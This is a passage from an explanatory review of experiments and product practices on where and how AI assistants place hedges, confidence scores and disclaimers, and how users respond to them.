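These explanations did not isolate the effect of the opening hedge either. Many expressed doubt again later, as the long "not sure" explanation of one physics question did in the middle. The reasons also changed with the tone. That question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The "not sure" version suggested that they might move in different directions, while the "sure" version correctly explained that they would move at the same velocity. In all but the nine-word versions, readers could therefore have lost confidence because of the weaker argument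 rather than the hedge.

Steyvers and colleagues then selected the judgements in which the strength of the hedge happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the AI's actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. UC Irvine (2025) said that uncertainty phrasing can help users "better gauge accuracy". No participant saw matched hedges throughout, so this was a simulation of what an assistant that always matched its hedges to its confidence might achieve.

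Hedges did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI's answers to the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. Hedges did raise accuracy in the medical experiment, where people could search the web. An opening hedge seems to help most when the reader can check the claim.

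### A tentative tone inside the sentence

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) tested milder hedges within the advice itself, such as "It's probably just". The researchers showed 115 people 15 AI-written replies about five health problems, including chest pain, heartburn and a child's fever. Eight replies had a confident tone and seven a tentative one. People generally thought the chatbot sounded confident either way, and tone made little difference to their views.

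This survey can't show that inline hedges are weaker than opening ones, because tone, accuracy and the presence of a disclaimer varied together in an unbalanced way, and everyone saw the replies in the same order. "It's probably just" is also an odd hedge, because "just" reassures the reader while "probably" expresses doubt. Participants reported what they would do in an imagined situation, and the researchers judged the accuracy of the advice without clinical review.

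Still, overlooking a hedge could be harmful, because people don't always recognize inaccurate advice. In the survey, 41 of the 115 people agreed that a reply about a headache with visual disturbance was accurate, although the researchers had labelled it inaccurate.

### Where each experiment put its hedge

In a review of research on verbal uncertainty in AI answers, Mei and colleagues listed studies that varied the strength of the hedge, whose perspective it took and how much text it covered. They did not list whether the hedge came before or after the claim. The puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues didn't vary the hedge's position either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares marks on individual words with whole-answer indicators, which differ in much more than order.

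| Study | Position of the hedge | What else varied | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Before the claim | Flat "Yes" or "No" removed, "it seems" added | Agreement and accuracy | First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9 |
| Zhou and colleagues, first task | Before an answer that people never saw | Wording and strength | Rely or look it up | 10% relied after doubtful openings, 86% after plain ones |
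| Steyvers and colleagues | Start of the explanation, sometimes repeated later | Length and the reasons given | Estimated chance that the AI was right, and own answers | Estimates followed the wording, but matching hedges to model confidence did not improve own answers |
| Rathi and colleagues | Before an answer that people never saw | Language and strength | Rely or look it up | Hedges discouraged reliance less in Japanese than in English |
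| *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* | Not compared | Language and strength | How confident the AI seemed | Interpretations differed between languages |
| Denecke and Gabarron | Inside the sentence | Accuracy, disclaimer and health problem | Ratings and stated intentions | Tone made little difference |

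## Experiments comparing highlighted words, whole-answer scores and disclaimers

An assistant can show uncertainty without hedging in the wording of its answer. It can colour low-confidence phrases, give one confidence score for the whole answer, or show only a standing disclaimer below every answer. Several experiments have compared these formats. The formats differ in placement much more than opening and closing hedges do, but they also differ in how the uncertainty looks and often in how the researchers estimated it.

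### Marks on words, on reasoning steps and on the whole answer

For *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, researchers asked 192 people in the United States, most of them graduates, eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and half of those answers were wrong. People could open the links in an answer or search Google in a panel beside it. One group of 48 saw no uncertainty information. The other three groups, of the same size, saw it in one of these forms:

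- Words: a red background behind individual words, darker where the model was less sure. Pointing at a word brought up its score, and a slider hid the fainter marks.
- Reasoning steps: a diagram with the main claim in one box, linked to boxes with arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- Whole answer: a bar showing a single percentage.

| | No marks | Words | Reasoning steps | Whole answer |
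|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Final answer was correct | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

Highlighted words reliably raised people's agreement with the AI, which is odd because the highlights were meant to show where the AI might be wrong. Whole-answer scores and disclaimers left agreement roughly unchanged but lowered people's confidence in their own answers. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

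Because the AI was right exactly half the time, the first two rows also show how often people accepted right and wrong answers:

acceptance of right answers = agreement + accuracy − 50%

acceptance of wrong answers = agreement − accuracy + 50%

Without highlighting, people accepted about 83% of correct answers and 52% of wrong ones. With highlighted words, they accepted about 88% and 58%. Highlighting made people slightly more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, but no better at telling them apart.

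The diagram of reasoning steps, by contrast, reduced checking. People who saw it opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no marks, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They didn't agree with the AI more often, so they weren't simply more trusting. The researchers suggest that people studied the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. One participant said they didn't verify because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". The diagram also included arguments against the claim, which may have made people feel they had already heard the other side.

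Location alone can't explain these results. The word scores came from the probabilities the model assigned as it wrote, whereas the scores for steps and whole answers were the model's self-reported confidence, and the researchers adjusted the step scores further. The red background, diagram and bar also looked very different. The researchers argue that each level needs its own method in practice, and that forcing one method on all three would have produced displays nobody would use. That is a fair reason to compare complete designs, but testing whether a score belongs beside a claim or below the answer would require showing the same score, in the same style, in both places.

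The scores could also fail to flag errors, which is a more basic problem because no format can then direct readers to them. The researchers deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates, because current models are often confident when wrong.

### Why red words made one group warier and another more trusting

Bo and colleagues also coloured words using the model's probabilities, but their participants became more cautious. They analysed data from 397 of the 400 people they recruited. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The advice came in one of four forms: plain, with a disclaimer added, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the answer left implicit, so people read an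 argument without being told which option it supported.

The two reliance rates below are for the logic questions, where half of the advice was right. Advice counts as "unhelpful" here if it would not have improved the person's answer.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighted words | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed helpful advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Kept own answer against unhelpful advice | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
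| Rate of following helpful advice divided by rate of following unhelpful advice | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

Highlighting raised resistance to unhelpful advice by 18 points, a change unlikely to be due to chance. Use of helpful advice fell by 14 points, though that drop could be due to chance. The gap between following helpful and unhelpful advice grew only from 10 points to 14, so people mostly followed the AI less, whether or not the advice was helpful.

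Similar marks therefore reduced reliance in one experiment and raised it in the other. A likely reason is that Bo's participants already had their own answer when they saw the red words, and could treat them as grounds for keeping it. The people with medical questions had no earlier answer and had to decide whether to believe a page of text. Marking a few words in red may have made the rest of the page look as though it had been checked. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* offers a similar explanation, that marks on words give "local reassurance". Neither experiment tested this explanation, and the tasks and displays also differed.

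Word probabilities are also a poor guide to which facts are doubtful. Bo and colleagues highlighted text in dark red if the model had given it a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. A low probability can reflect uncertainty about a fact, but it can also mean that there were several good ways to phrase it. In "The library welcomed its first readers in 1931", the word "welcomed" might be highlighted because "received" would have done just as well, even if the model gave the year a high probability.

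Participants were told what the two colours meant but not how the researchers had chosen the words. They rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the AI than after right ones. In the medical experiment, some people said the red words helped them see where to look, and others called them "visual noise".

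### A disclaimer that helped with logic but not with jars

Of Bo's three interventions, only the disclaimer reliably raised the ratio in the last row of the table (p = .04). It appeared after the advice, where a closing hedge would go.

Although the same disclaimer followed right and wrong advice, it could still help by making people read more carefully. Careful reading may expose a flaw in an argument about a logic question, but it can't reveal how many chickpeas are hidden in the middle of a jar. That would explain why the disclaimer did not reliably improve the ratio in the estimation task, however strictly the researchers defined reliance. In that task, it seems to have made people warier of advice in general. Near-total adoption fell from 32% to 21% for unhelpful advice and from 47% to 39% for helpful advice, though the drop for helpful advice could be chance.

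The timing data don't fit this explanation very well, though. Careful reading takes time, but people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice, relative to their first answer, as people who saw plain advice. The highlighted and implicit versions did slow people down.

The result may also be luck. Following their preregistered plan, Bo and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and they acknowledge that a correction could change which results count as significant. On the logic task alone they compared three interventions with plain advice. If none of them had any effect on the ratio, and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still reach p = .04 or lower about 11.5% of the time:

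1 − 0.96³ ≈ 0.115

The ratio was also calculated at three thresholds for the estimation task, which made a chance result more likely. Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ reliably between the groups. The finding is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more people, but not to prefer a disclaimer to a hedge that varies with the answer.

Leaving the answer implicit had a clearer drawback. In the estimation task, people had to do the last step of the arithmetic to find the number the AI recommended. Counting any movement towards the advice as reliance, they used helpful advice 67% of the time, compared with 91% when the AI stated the number, apparently because many decided the arithmetic wasn't worth doing.

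### Labels, percentages and sources under the answer

The largest comparison of formats used screenshots. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was right for some people and wrong for others. Under it was one of the following, or nothing at all:

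- a small label saying that confidence was high or low
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of the sources
- source icons, with a sentence in the answer about how far sources agreed

Among people who saw a confidence level in some form, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Correct answers also received 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, even though one of the wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day. The researchers assigned confidence levels without regard to whether the answer was right, and found no sign that people gave the levels less weight when the answer was wrong. A chatbot that labels a mistake "high confidence" will therefore make it slightly more believable.

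The format made little difference. The small label produced somewhat more trust than the percentage (a difference of 0.13 standard deviations) and left a better overall impression than the bubble. No two formats differed reliably in how accurate they made the answer seem. After the researchers told people whether the answer was right, trust no longer differed between formats and depended instead on whether the chatbot had been right. The labels, bubbles and percentages all appeared below the answer, so this part of the experiment varied their appearance while keeping their position roughly constant. It suggests that appearance alone has a small effect on first impressions, at least when people see a single screenshot.

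The version with a sentence about sources did change the sentence's position, but by accident. In the plant answer, the high-confidence wording ("Plant experts agree") came first, and the low-confidence wording, a suggestion to double-check, came last. Comparing the two therefore can't separate the strength of the message from its position.

Warren and colleagues had also interviewed eight people about what a confidence score meant to them. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several people changed their interpretation during the interview. Most said they preferred percentages because they seemed exact, but that exactness helps little if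 readers don't know what the percentage measures.

One interviewee proposed putting the uncertain parts in bold and asking readers to fact-check them. This would make clear which words the doubt covered, but readers might still not check them. The experiment cannot show whether they would, because it measured what people thought of the chatbot and not whether they acted on its answers.

### Showing readers which claims to check first

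Mei and colleagues watched people check AI answers. They built U-Lens, a program that highlights doubtful words, sentences and relations between claims in a long answer, lists them with the most doubtful first, and explains why each might be wrong and how to check it. They compared it with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same statistical estimate of whether a statement was likely to be true, except that U-Lens used a different method to find doubtful relations.

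Eighteen people used both displays, sentence labels and U-Lens, on different texts. They had to prepare an AI-written text for a teammate and could check only five things. With sentence labels, they used an average of 1.75 of the five checks on things that contained no error, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. They also finished sooner with U-Lens, in about 22 minutes instead of 29.

People correctly judged whether the statements they checked were true 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% of the time with labels, a difference that could be chance in so small a group. Knowing where to look saved effort, but people still had to find a source and judge its content.

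It is unclear how much of the saving came from the more precise marks, because U-Lens also ranked the claims, explained the doubts and suggested what to do. One participant made the case for precision by asking about a low-confidence sentence, "what exactly are you questioning?"

Highlighting specific words can also draw attention away from the unmarked text. Six of the 18 participants worried that following the highlights interrupted their reading or made them understand the whole text less well, and one admitted not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. If the program fails to highlight an error, these readers are less likely to catch it.

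### A disclaimer at the top or at the end

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) is the most direct test of where a disclaimer should go, but it is also one of the weakest experiments. In it, 52 people read short paragraphs of advice about finance, health or AI and gave 378 sets of ratings. A disclaimer appeared as a banner above the text, in small type after it, in bold type after it, or not at all. People then rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, from 1 to 5.

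| Disclaimer | Ratings | Average reported influence |
|---|---|---|
| Banner at the top | 94 | 3.26 |
| Small type at the end | 99 | 3.23 |
| Bold type at the end | 86 | 3.40 |
| None | 99 | 3.12 |

The differences were not statistically significant, but the last row shows that the question did not measure the disclaimer's influence. People who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, presumably because the question made no sense to them and they chose something near the middle of the scale. If the answers barely change when the disclaimer is missing, they can't be expected to change much when it moves from the bottom to the top.

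The sample was also too small to rule out a useful difference. The bold disclaimer at the end scored 0.14 points higher than the banner at the top, with a margin of error of about 0.35 points either way if the ratings are treated as independent, which they weren't quite. The disclaimer at the end could therefore have had half a point more influence than the one at the top, or slightly less. Todkar reports no figures for trust by position, so the experiment can't show whether any of the disclaimers made people trust the advice less.

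Other tests of general disclaimers have mostly compared them with no disclaimer. In a German experiment, 508 people read a chat in which a bot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first read that the bot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The warning had no reliable effect on how trustworthy people found the bot or how credible they found its information. More than half failed a question checking whether they remembered being told about the sources, so many of them may not have absorbed the warning. But the results were much the same among people who passed.

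In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on whether people notice AI errors while working on a task. General warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. In one experiment it covers, Kıyak and colleagues gave medical students the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and the students took its diagnostic advice about as readily as students who saw no warning. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Cabrera and colleagues found that such descriptions helped people catch errors in three tasks.

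### Risk cards before the conversation

A longer warning can lower trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) assigned 500 Americans to five groups. One group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other four worked through a set of risk cards before the chat began. Each card named a risk, gave an example conversation about health and explained what was wrong with the AI's reply. People had to wait five seconds before moving on, and they had to say how important the risk was and whether they had known about it.

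Everyone then viewed the same five conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness. Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 in the group that saw only the disclaimer and 2.73 in the groups that saw cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about risks specific to health lowered trust more than cards about general risks, although all the examples concerned health. Adding an explanation of how language models work made no reliable difference.

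People's confidence about deciding when to use AI averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had also expected the cards to increase this confidence. In their comments, many people said they would now verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. This is understandable, since people can learn from a card that models invent facts, but not which fact in the next answer is invented.

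An exploratory analysis compared people by their prior knowledge of AI, measured with a two-question quiz. With the plain disclaimer, people who scored lowest trusted the AI most and were surest that they knew when to use it. The cards brought their trust and this confidence closer to those of people who scored well. Only the people who scored well became more confident about their decisions after seeing the cards.

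The effect also depended on what people wanted from the AI. After the cards, they felt less comfortable using it instead of a search engine for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment. With or without the cards, they preferred it to a search engine for companionship.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether the cards should come first. They were longer than the disclaimer, more detailed and much harder to skip, and any of these differences could explain the fall in trust. The experiment also didn't measure whether people accepted or rejected particular answers. A general fall in trust could mean that people followed fewer mistakes, ignored more good advice, or both.

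### Readers who take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty

A warning might even raise trust if people admire the system for giving it. One of Todkar's participants said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information. Todkar calls this a "transparency paradox" and argues that disclaimers can make people overconfident. Someone interviewed by Warren and colleagues saw a low-confidence label as the company's way of saying it was at least trying.

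Trusting a source more because it admits doubt can be reasonable. A friend who says "I'm not sure" when they're unsure is more useful than one who never does, because their other statements become more reliable. The same is true of an assistant that tends to hedge on the answers it gets wrong. A disclaimer shown with every answer isn't a reason for more trust, because a careless system can display it as easily as a careful one.

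There is little evidence that the effect is common. Todkar's claim rests on participants' comments, and he reports no trust ratings by disclaimer condition, so we can't tell whether people who saw a disclaimer trusted the text more than people who didn't. Neither the sunscreen warning nor the opening hedges that Kim and colleagues tested raised trust in the AI. Some people clearly read a disclaimer as honesty, but these experiments provide no evidence that enough people do so to raise average trust.

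### Getting used to the warning

People respond less to a signal the more often they encounter it, which psychologists call habituation. Bo and colleagues showed each participant their disclaimer four times. They say it might stop working in long-term use, and suggest that it may suit new or occasional users best.

In the paragraphs about AI, the banner at the top had the lowest reported influence of any condition, at 3.11, compared with 3.12 for no disclaimer. Todkar claims this is a sign of habituation, but the difference is too small to support that, since those paragraphs received only 153 ratings across all four conditions. Detecting habituation would require showing that the same person responded less to later disclaimers than to earlier ones, and Todkar reports no such analysis. Zhou, Tu and colleagues showed participants the cards once and leave open whether the effect lasts.

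There is still good reason to expect people to stop reading a standing disclaimer, because it gives them no new information. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. If all 1,000 carry a disclaimer, an answer with a disclaimer has a 10% chance of being wrong, which is what the user would have assumed without it. Now suppose the assistant instead hedges 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. A hedged answer then has a 40% chance of being wrong (60 out of 150), and an unhedged answer has a chance of just under 5% (40 out of 850). Users who skip these hedges therefore miss a useful warning, unlike those who skip the disclaimer.

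This makes hedges more likely to hold people's attention, but only if they continue to appear mostly in wrong answers. If the assistant also hedged 60% of its right answers, a hedged answer would be no more likely to be wrong than any other, and users would have no more reason to read the hedge than the disclaimer, wherever the hedge appeared.

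## Where AI products put their hedges and how users respond

Chat assistants commonly show a standing disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", below the conversation. Companies also attach warnings to answers on sensitive subjects and give their models instructions on when to hedge. Some of those instructions are public and show how much thought developers have given to where a hedge should go.

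### Health warnings behind "Show more"

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above search results. *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a 2026 Guardian story by Andrew Gregory published in the Irish Examiner, reports that people who search for medical advice see no disclaimer at first. The warning appears only after they click "Show more", below all the additional advice and in smaller, lighter type.

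A reader can therefore miss the warning by not clicking, not reading to the end or overlooking the faint text. The story doesn't report how many people click. In the experiment on intelligence forecasts, fewer than half of the people given a link to the table of probabilities opened it, even though they had been asked to interpret the words in it. People who want a quick answer about a symptom are probably the least likely to click, and may also be the quickest to act on what they read.

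Google has said that AI Overviews tell people when they should seek expert advice or verify the information. In January 2026, it responded to an earlier Guardian story on wrong health advice. According to Search Engine Journal, Google called many of the newspaper's examples "incomplete screenshots" and said that, as far as it could tell, the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. If those recommendations appeared below the part shown in the screenshots, Google and the Guardian could both be right about what the summaries contained, and the disagreement would be about where the recommendations were placed.

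Pat Pataranutaporn, a professor at MIT, told the Guardian, in remarks quoted by MIT News, that leaving out disclaimers at first view is dangerous because a disclaimer interrupts people's automatic trust and makes them engage more critically. Moving the warning to the top would let more people see it, but it is doubtful that they would rely on the advice any less, since general disclaimers have had weak and mixed effects in experiments. A recommendation to see a doctor can also be sensible even when every claim in the summary is right, so unlike a hedge, it doesn't show the reader which claim might be wrong.

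### OpenAI's advice on expressing uncertainty

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does, and to hedge more explicitly when the doubt or the stakes are higher. If a model has a leading guess but could easily be wrong, OpenAI suggests "I think", "I believe" or "It might be". If it has no leading guess, OpenAI suggests "I don't know" or "I'm not sure".

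Most of these phrases naturally open a sentence, but OpenAI doesn't ask for opening hedges. It comments directly on position only once, saying that when a significant part of an answer is uncertain, the model can add a qualifier "near the relevant part of the response or at the end". OpenAI expresses no preference between the two, although a vague qualifier at the end can seem to apply to the whole answer. It does want the qualifier to explain the uncertainty, which would solve this problem if the explanation named the doubtful claim.

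The examples in the *Model Spec* put hedges in every position:

| Request | Reply | Position of the hedge | OpenAI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age | "Estimates suggest that over 100 species" | Inline | Compliant |
| Poem with 9 or 13 syllables in each line | The poem, then a suggestion to double-check the syllables | Closing | Compliant |
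| Hard maths problem | A flawed solution, then a note that one assumption may be untrue | Closing | Minor issues |
| MD5 hash of "hello" | "If I remember correctly, it's", then the right hash | Opening | Minor issues |
| MD5 hash of "gremlin" | "I believe it's", then a wrong hash | Opening | Violation |

An MD5 hash is a string of characters that a program calculates from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model can memorise it, but a model that doesn't know the hash of "gremlin" has no realistic chance of guessing it. OpenAI judges each response by whether the answer is right and whether it needed a hedge. The opening hedges do worse in the table only because OpenAI attached them to an answer that needed no hedge and to one that the model should not have given.

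OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the answer has probability *p* of being right:

- confident answer: 4p
- hedged answer: 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p
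- no answer: 2

For the library's opening date, with *p* at 70%, the confident answer scores 2.8 on average, the hedged one 2.4 and no answer 2, so the model should state the date without a hedge. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead of 0, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, but the confident answer averages only 1.6 and the hedged one is best. The case for a hedge therefore depends on how much worse a confident mistake is than the other outcomes, and OpenAI gives no figures for that. Its own examples don't strictly follow the ranking. In the maths problem, a flawed solution with a hedge has "minor issues", while replying only that the question is too hard is a violation.

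By default, OpenAI tells models not to give percentages or confidence intervals for their uncertainty. This makes conversation more natural but leaves out the numbers that helped readers interpret words like "likely". OpenAI also groups "I think" with "I believe", although people in the small experiment by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues relied more on answers that opened with "I believe" than on those that opened with "I think". For uncertain quantities, OpenAI recommends round numbers and words such as "about" and "around", which make a claim less precise without clearly showing doubt.

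### Fewer caveats in 2026

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a later update to the *Model Spec*, in August 2026, that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI also updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 to put the most important information "upfront" more reliably in advice and how-to answers. In March it released GPT-5.3 Instant, which it said would produce fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing".

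Both changes could affect hedges, even though neither is about their position. If a model treats the answer as the most important information, any hedge will tend to move into the answer sentence or after it. Removing caveats could help users if the model had been attaching them to correct answers, since the remaining hedges would then be better warnings. If the model dropped caveats from correct and incorrect answers alike, users would just see fewer warnings. It is unclear from the release notes which happened.

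Written instructions also describe what a company wants, which may differ from what its models do. OpenAI calls the *Model Spec* partly a target and doesn't claim that its models follow it perfectly. In tests covering the whole document, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures are averages over everything from tone to safety, so a model could score well overall and still hedge badly.

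### From a closing reminder to brief caveats at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes many of the system prompts for Claude, its assistant. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes one from July 2024, written for Claude Opus 3, that specified where to put a hedge. If an answer contained a lot of precise information about a very obscure subject, Claude was to end with "a succinct reminder that it may hallucinate", meaning that it might make things up.

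Anthropic defined an obscure subject as one whose details probably appear no more than once or twice on the internet, and told Claude to leave out the reminder when the information was likely to be common. This made the reminder more informative than a line under every answer. But it still depended on how obscure the subject was, not on Claude's confidence in each claim. An answer about an obscure library would have ended with a warning about "questions like this", and the reader could not have told that the opening date was much less certain than the designer's name.

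The practice wasn't uniform even in July 2024, since Anthropic's prompt that month for the smaller Claude Haiku 3 didn't include an instruction to add the closing reminder. Two prompts for the next Haiku model, Claude Haiku 3.5, did. One of them also instructed Claude to warn users, whenever it cited an article or book, that the citation might be invented and that they should check it. The same prompt limited caveats to one sentence per answer, so an answer with two uncertain claims has to cover both in that sentence or leave one caveat out.

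In its 2026 prompts, Anthropic's general advice on caveats covers their length but not their position. The April prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 asks Claude to disclose caveats briefly and keep most of the answer on its main point. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, makes the same request: "Disclaimers and caveats are brief". Anthropic does specify a position for one kind of note, which concerns the user's wellbeing rather than the answer's accuracy. When someone asks a factual question about suicide or self-harm, Claude should end its answer by acknowledging that the topic is sensitive and offering to help the person find support.

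Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the September prompt with the previous Fable model's and found that the line about brief caveats was new. It was new only to the Fable models, since the April prompt for Opus 4.7 had similar wording. Willison also warns that Anthropic doesn't publish everything. When he asked Claude about a tool that the prompt didn't mention, Claude described further blocks of instructions, including some on web search and citations. Those could also contain rules about hedges. The published prompts apply to Anthropic's own website and mobile apps, so companies that build products on Claude through its API have to write their own.

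### What users wrote after a hedged answer

Biswas and Lin used records of real conversations to study how people respond, because instructions and interfaces can't show this. They took conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations. The rest came from WildChat, whose users agreed to have their ChatGPT conversations recorded. The conversations ran up to October 2025.

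Biswas and Lin found 368,644 cases in which the answer contained something a person could check and the user's next message engaged with it. A language model sorted those messages into three groups:

- Checking: the user asked for evidence, an explanation or confirmation, as in "What is your source?"
- Challenging: the user said the answer was wrong or proposed a different one.
- Accepting: the user carried on without visibly doing either.

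Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. Only one person reviewed samples, without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with 89% of the labels for checking, 92% for challenging and 81% for accepting. The review didn't measure how many checks or challenges the model had missed.

The researchers then used relative risk ratios to estimate how each feature of an answer was related to the user's next message. Suppose that after answers without a hedge, 10 users check for every 70 who accept. A ratio of 1.10 means that after comparable answers with a hedge, 11 users check for every 70 who accept.

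| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Words of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Words of confidence | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Disclaimer, limitation or condition | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Mention of research, experts or reports | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

All of these differ reliably from 1 except the 0.96 for confidence and checking. The figures for web addresses come from a model with less detailed controls because only 1.33% of the answers contained a web address.

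Words of uncertainty had one of the weakest relationships in the table, but they were the only feature reliably linked more closely to checking than to challenging. The difference was just 6%. It was larger in technical help conversations, where users were slightly more likely to check an uncertain answer (1.08) and less likely to challenge it (0.86). Perhaps someone who has read that a fix might not work asks what to try next instead of complaining that it failed. In conversations that began as a search for information, both ratios were 1.08.

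The user's purpose predicted their next message better than the wording of the answer did. Biswas and Lin tested how well different information predicted whether a user would accept, check or challenge an answer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Features of the answer scored 0.551. The topic and aim of the user's first message, combined with how far the conversation had gone, scored 0.592. Both scores are low, which suggests that these data leave out most of what determines a user's reaction.

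The researchers' method of detecting hedges also limits the result. They searched for a list of expressions anywhere in the answer, so opening, inline and closing hedges all counted the same. A long answer with one "may be" about a side issue counted as uncertain. The list excluded "think" on its own because people often use the word without expressing doubt, so the search would miss many answers that begin "I think". The reviewer checked a sample of about 20 answers flagged as uncertain and agreed with 72% of them. Errors like these tend to make a real relationship look weaker.

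The search flagged hedging words in 62% of Grok's answers. Even if more than a quarter of those flags were wrong, hedging words would still be so common that their presence alone would do little to help users decide which answers to check.

### Why logs can't show what a hedge caused

Assistants probably hedge more on hard questions, and people have more reason to check the answers to those questions. Hedging and checking could therefore be correlated even if no user ever noticed a hedge.

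Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones. It hedges 10% of the easy answers and 50% of the hard ones. Users ignore the hedges, check 5% of the easy answers and 15% of the hard ones, and accept the rest.

| | Easy answers | Hard answers | Answers checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 100 | 500 | 80 | 13.3% |
| Not hedged | 900 | 500 | 120 | 8.6% |

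The relative risk ratio for hedging is about 1.6, far above the 1.10 in the real data, although hedges have no effect in this example. Biswas and Lin adjusted for topic, the user's aim, answer length, model version and the point in the conversation. But two questions on the same topic can differ greatly in difficulty, and the researchers didn't measure difficulty or whether the answers were right. The high ratio for web addresses may have a similar explanation. A link probably doesn't make people doubt an answer, but assistants may provide links mostly for factual questions, which are also the ones people want to verify.

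Users also differ in how often they question answers. In one in ten conversations with at least five suitable exchanges, the user checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. Users checked 21.9% of answers when they had just checked the previous one, compared with 8.2% when they had just accepted it. Most of that gap remained after the messages within each conversation were shuffled, so it came mainly from differences between conversations. A sceptical user who asks difficult questions will receive many hedges and challenge many answers, even if the hedges cause none of those challenges.

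Logs also leave out much of what people do with an answer. Biswas and Lin could include an answer only if the user replied to it, but someone who reads the library's opening date and prints it in a leaflet might never write another message. Someone who looks up the date on another website and then asks a new question counts as accepting the answer. The records also don't include clicks on sources. Nobody marked the answers as right or wrong, so a challenge might be a user catching a mistake or rejecting a correct answer, and researchers can't use the logs to tell overreliance from underreliance.

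These gaps would matter even in a study that recorded where each hedge appeared. If an opening hedge sent people straight to a search engine, while a closing hedge led them to reply "Are you sure?", the logs would contain many checks after closing hedges and few after opening ones, even though people had checked equally often in both cases. Looking the date up elsewhere is also the better check, because "Are you sure?" only returns the question to the system that gave the doubtful answer. A company could avoid these problems by randomly varying where the same hedge appears in otherwise identical answers and recording what users open next, but the conversations in ShareChat and WildChat came from ordinary use, where nobody randomized the hedges.

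## Training a model to state confidence before, within or after its answer

Wherever a company places a hedge in an answer, the model still needs to hedge the right claims. A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and each can depend only on the text before it, so a hedge at the start is based on less text than a hedge at the end. The experiments on this compared a model's stated confidence with its accuracy or consistency, but none measured whether users relied on the answers.

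### What a hedge can draw on

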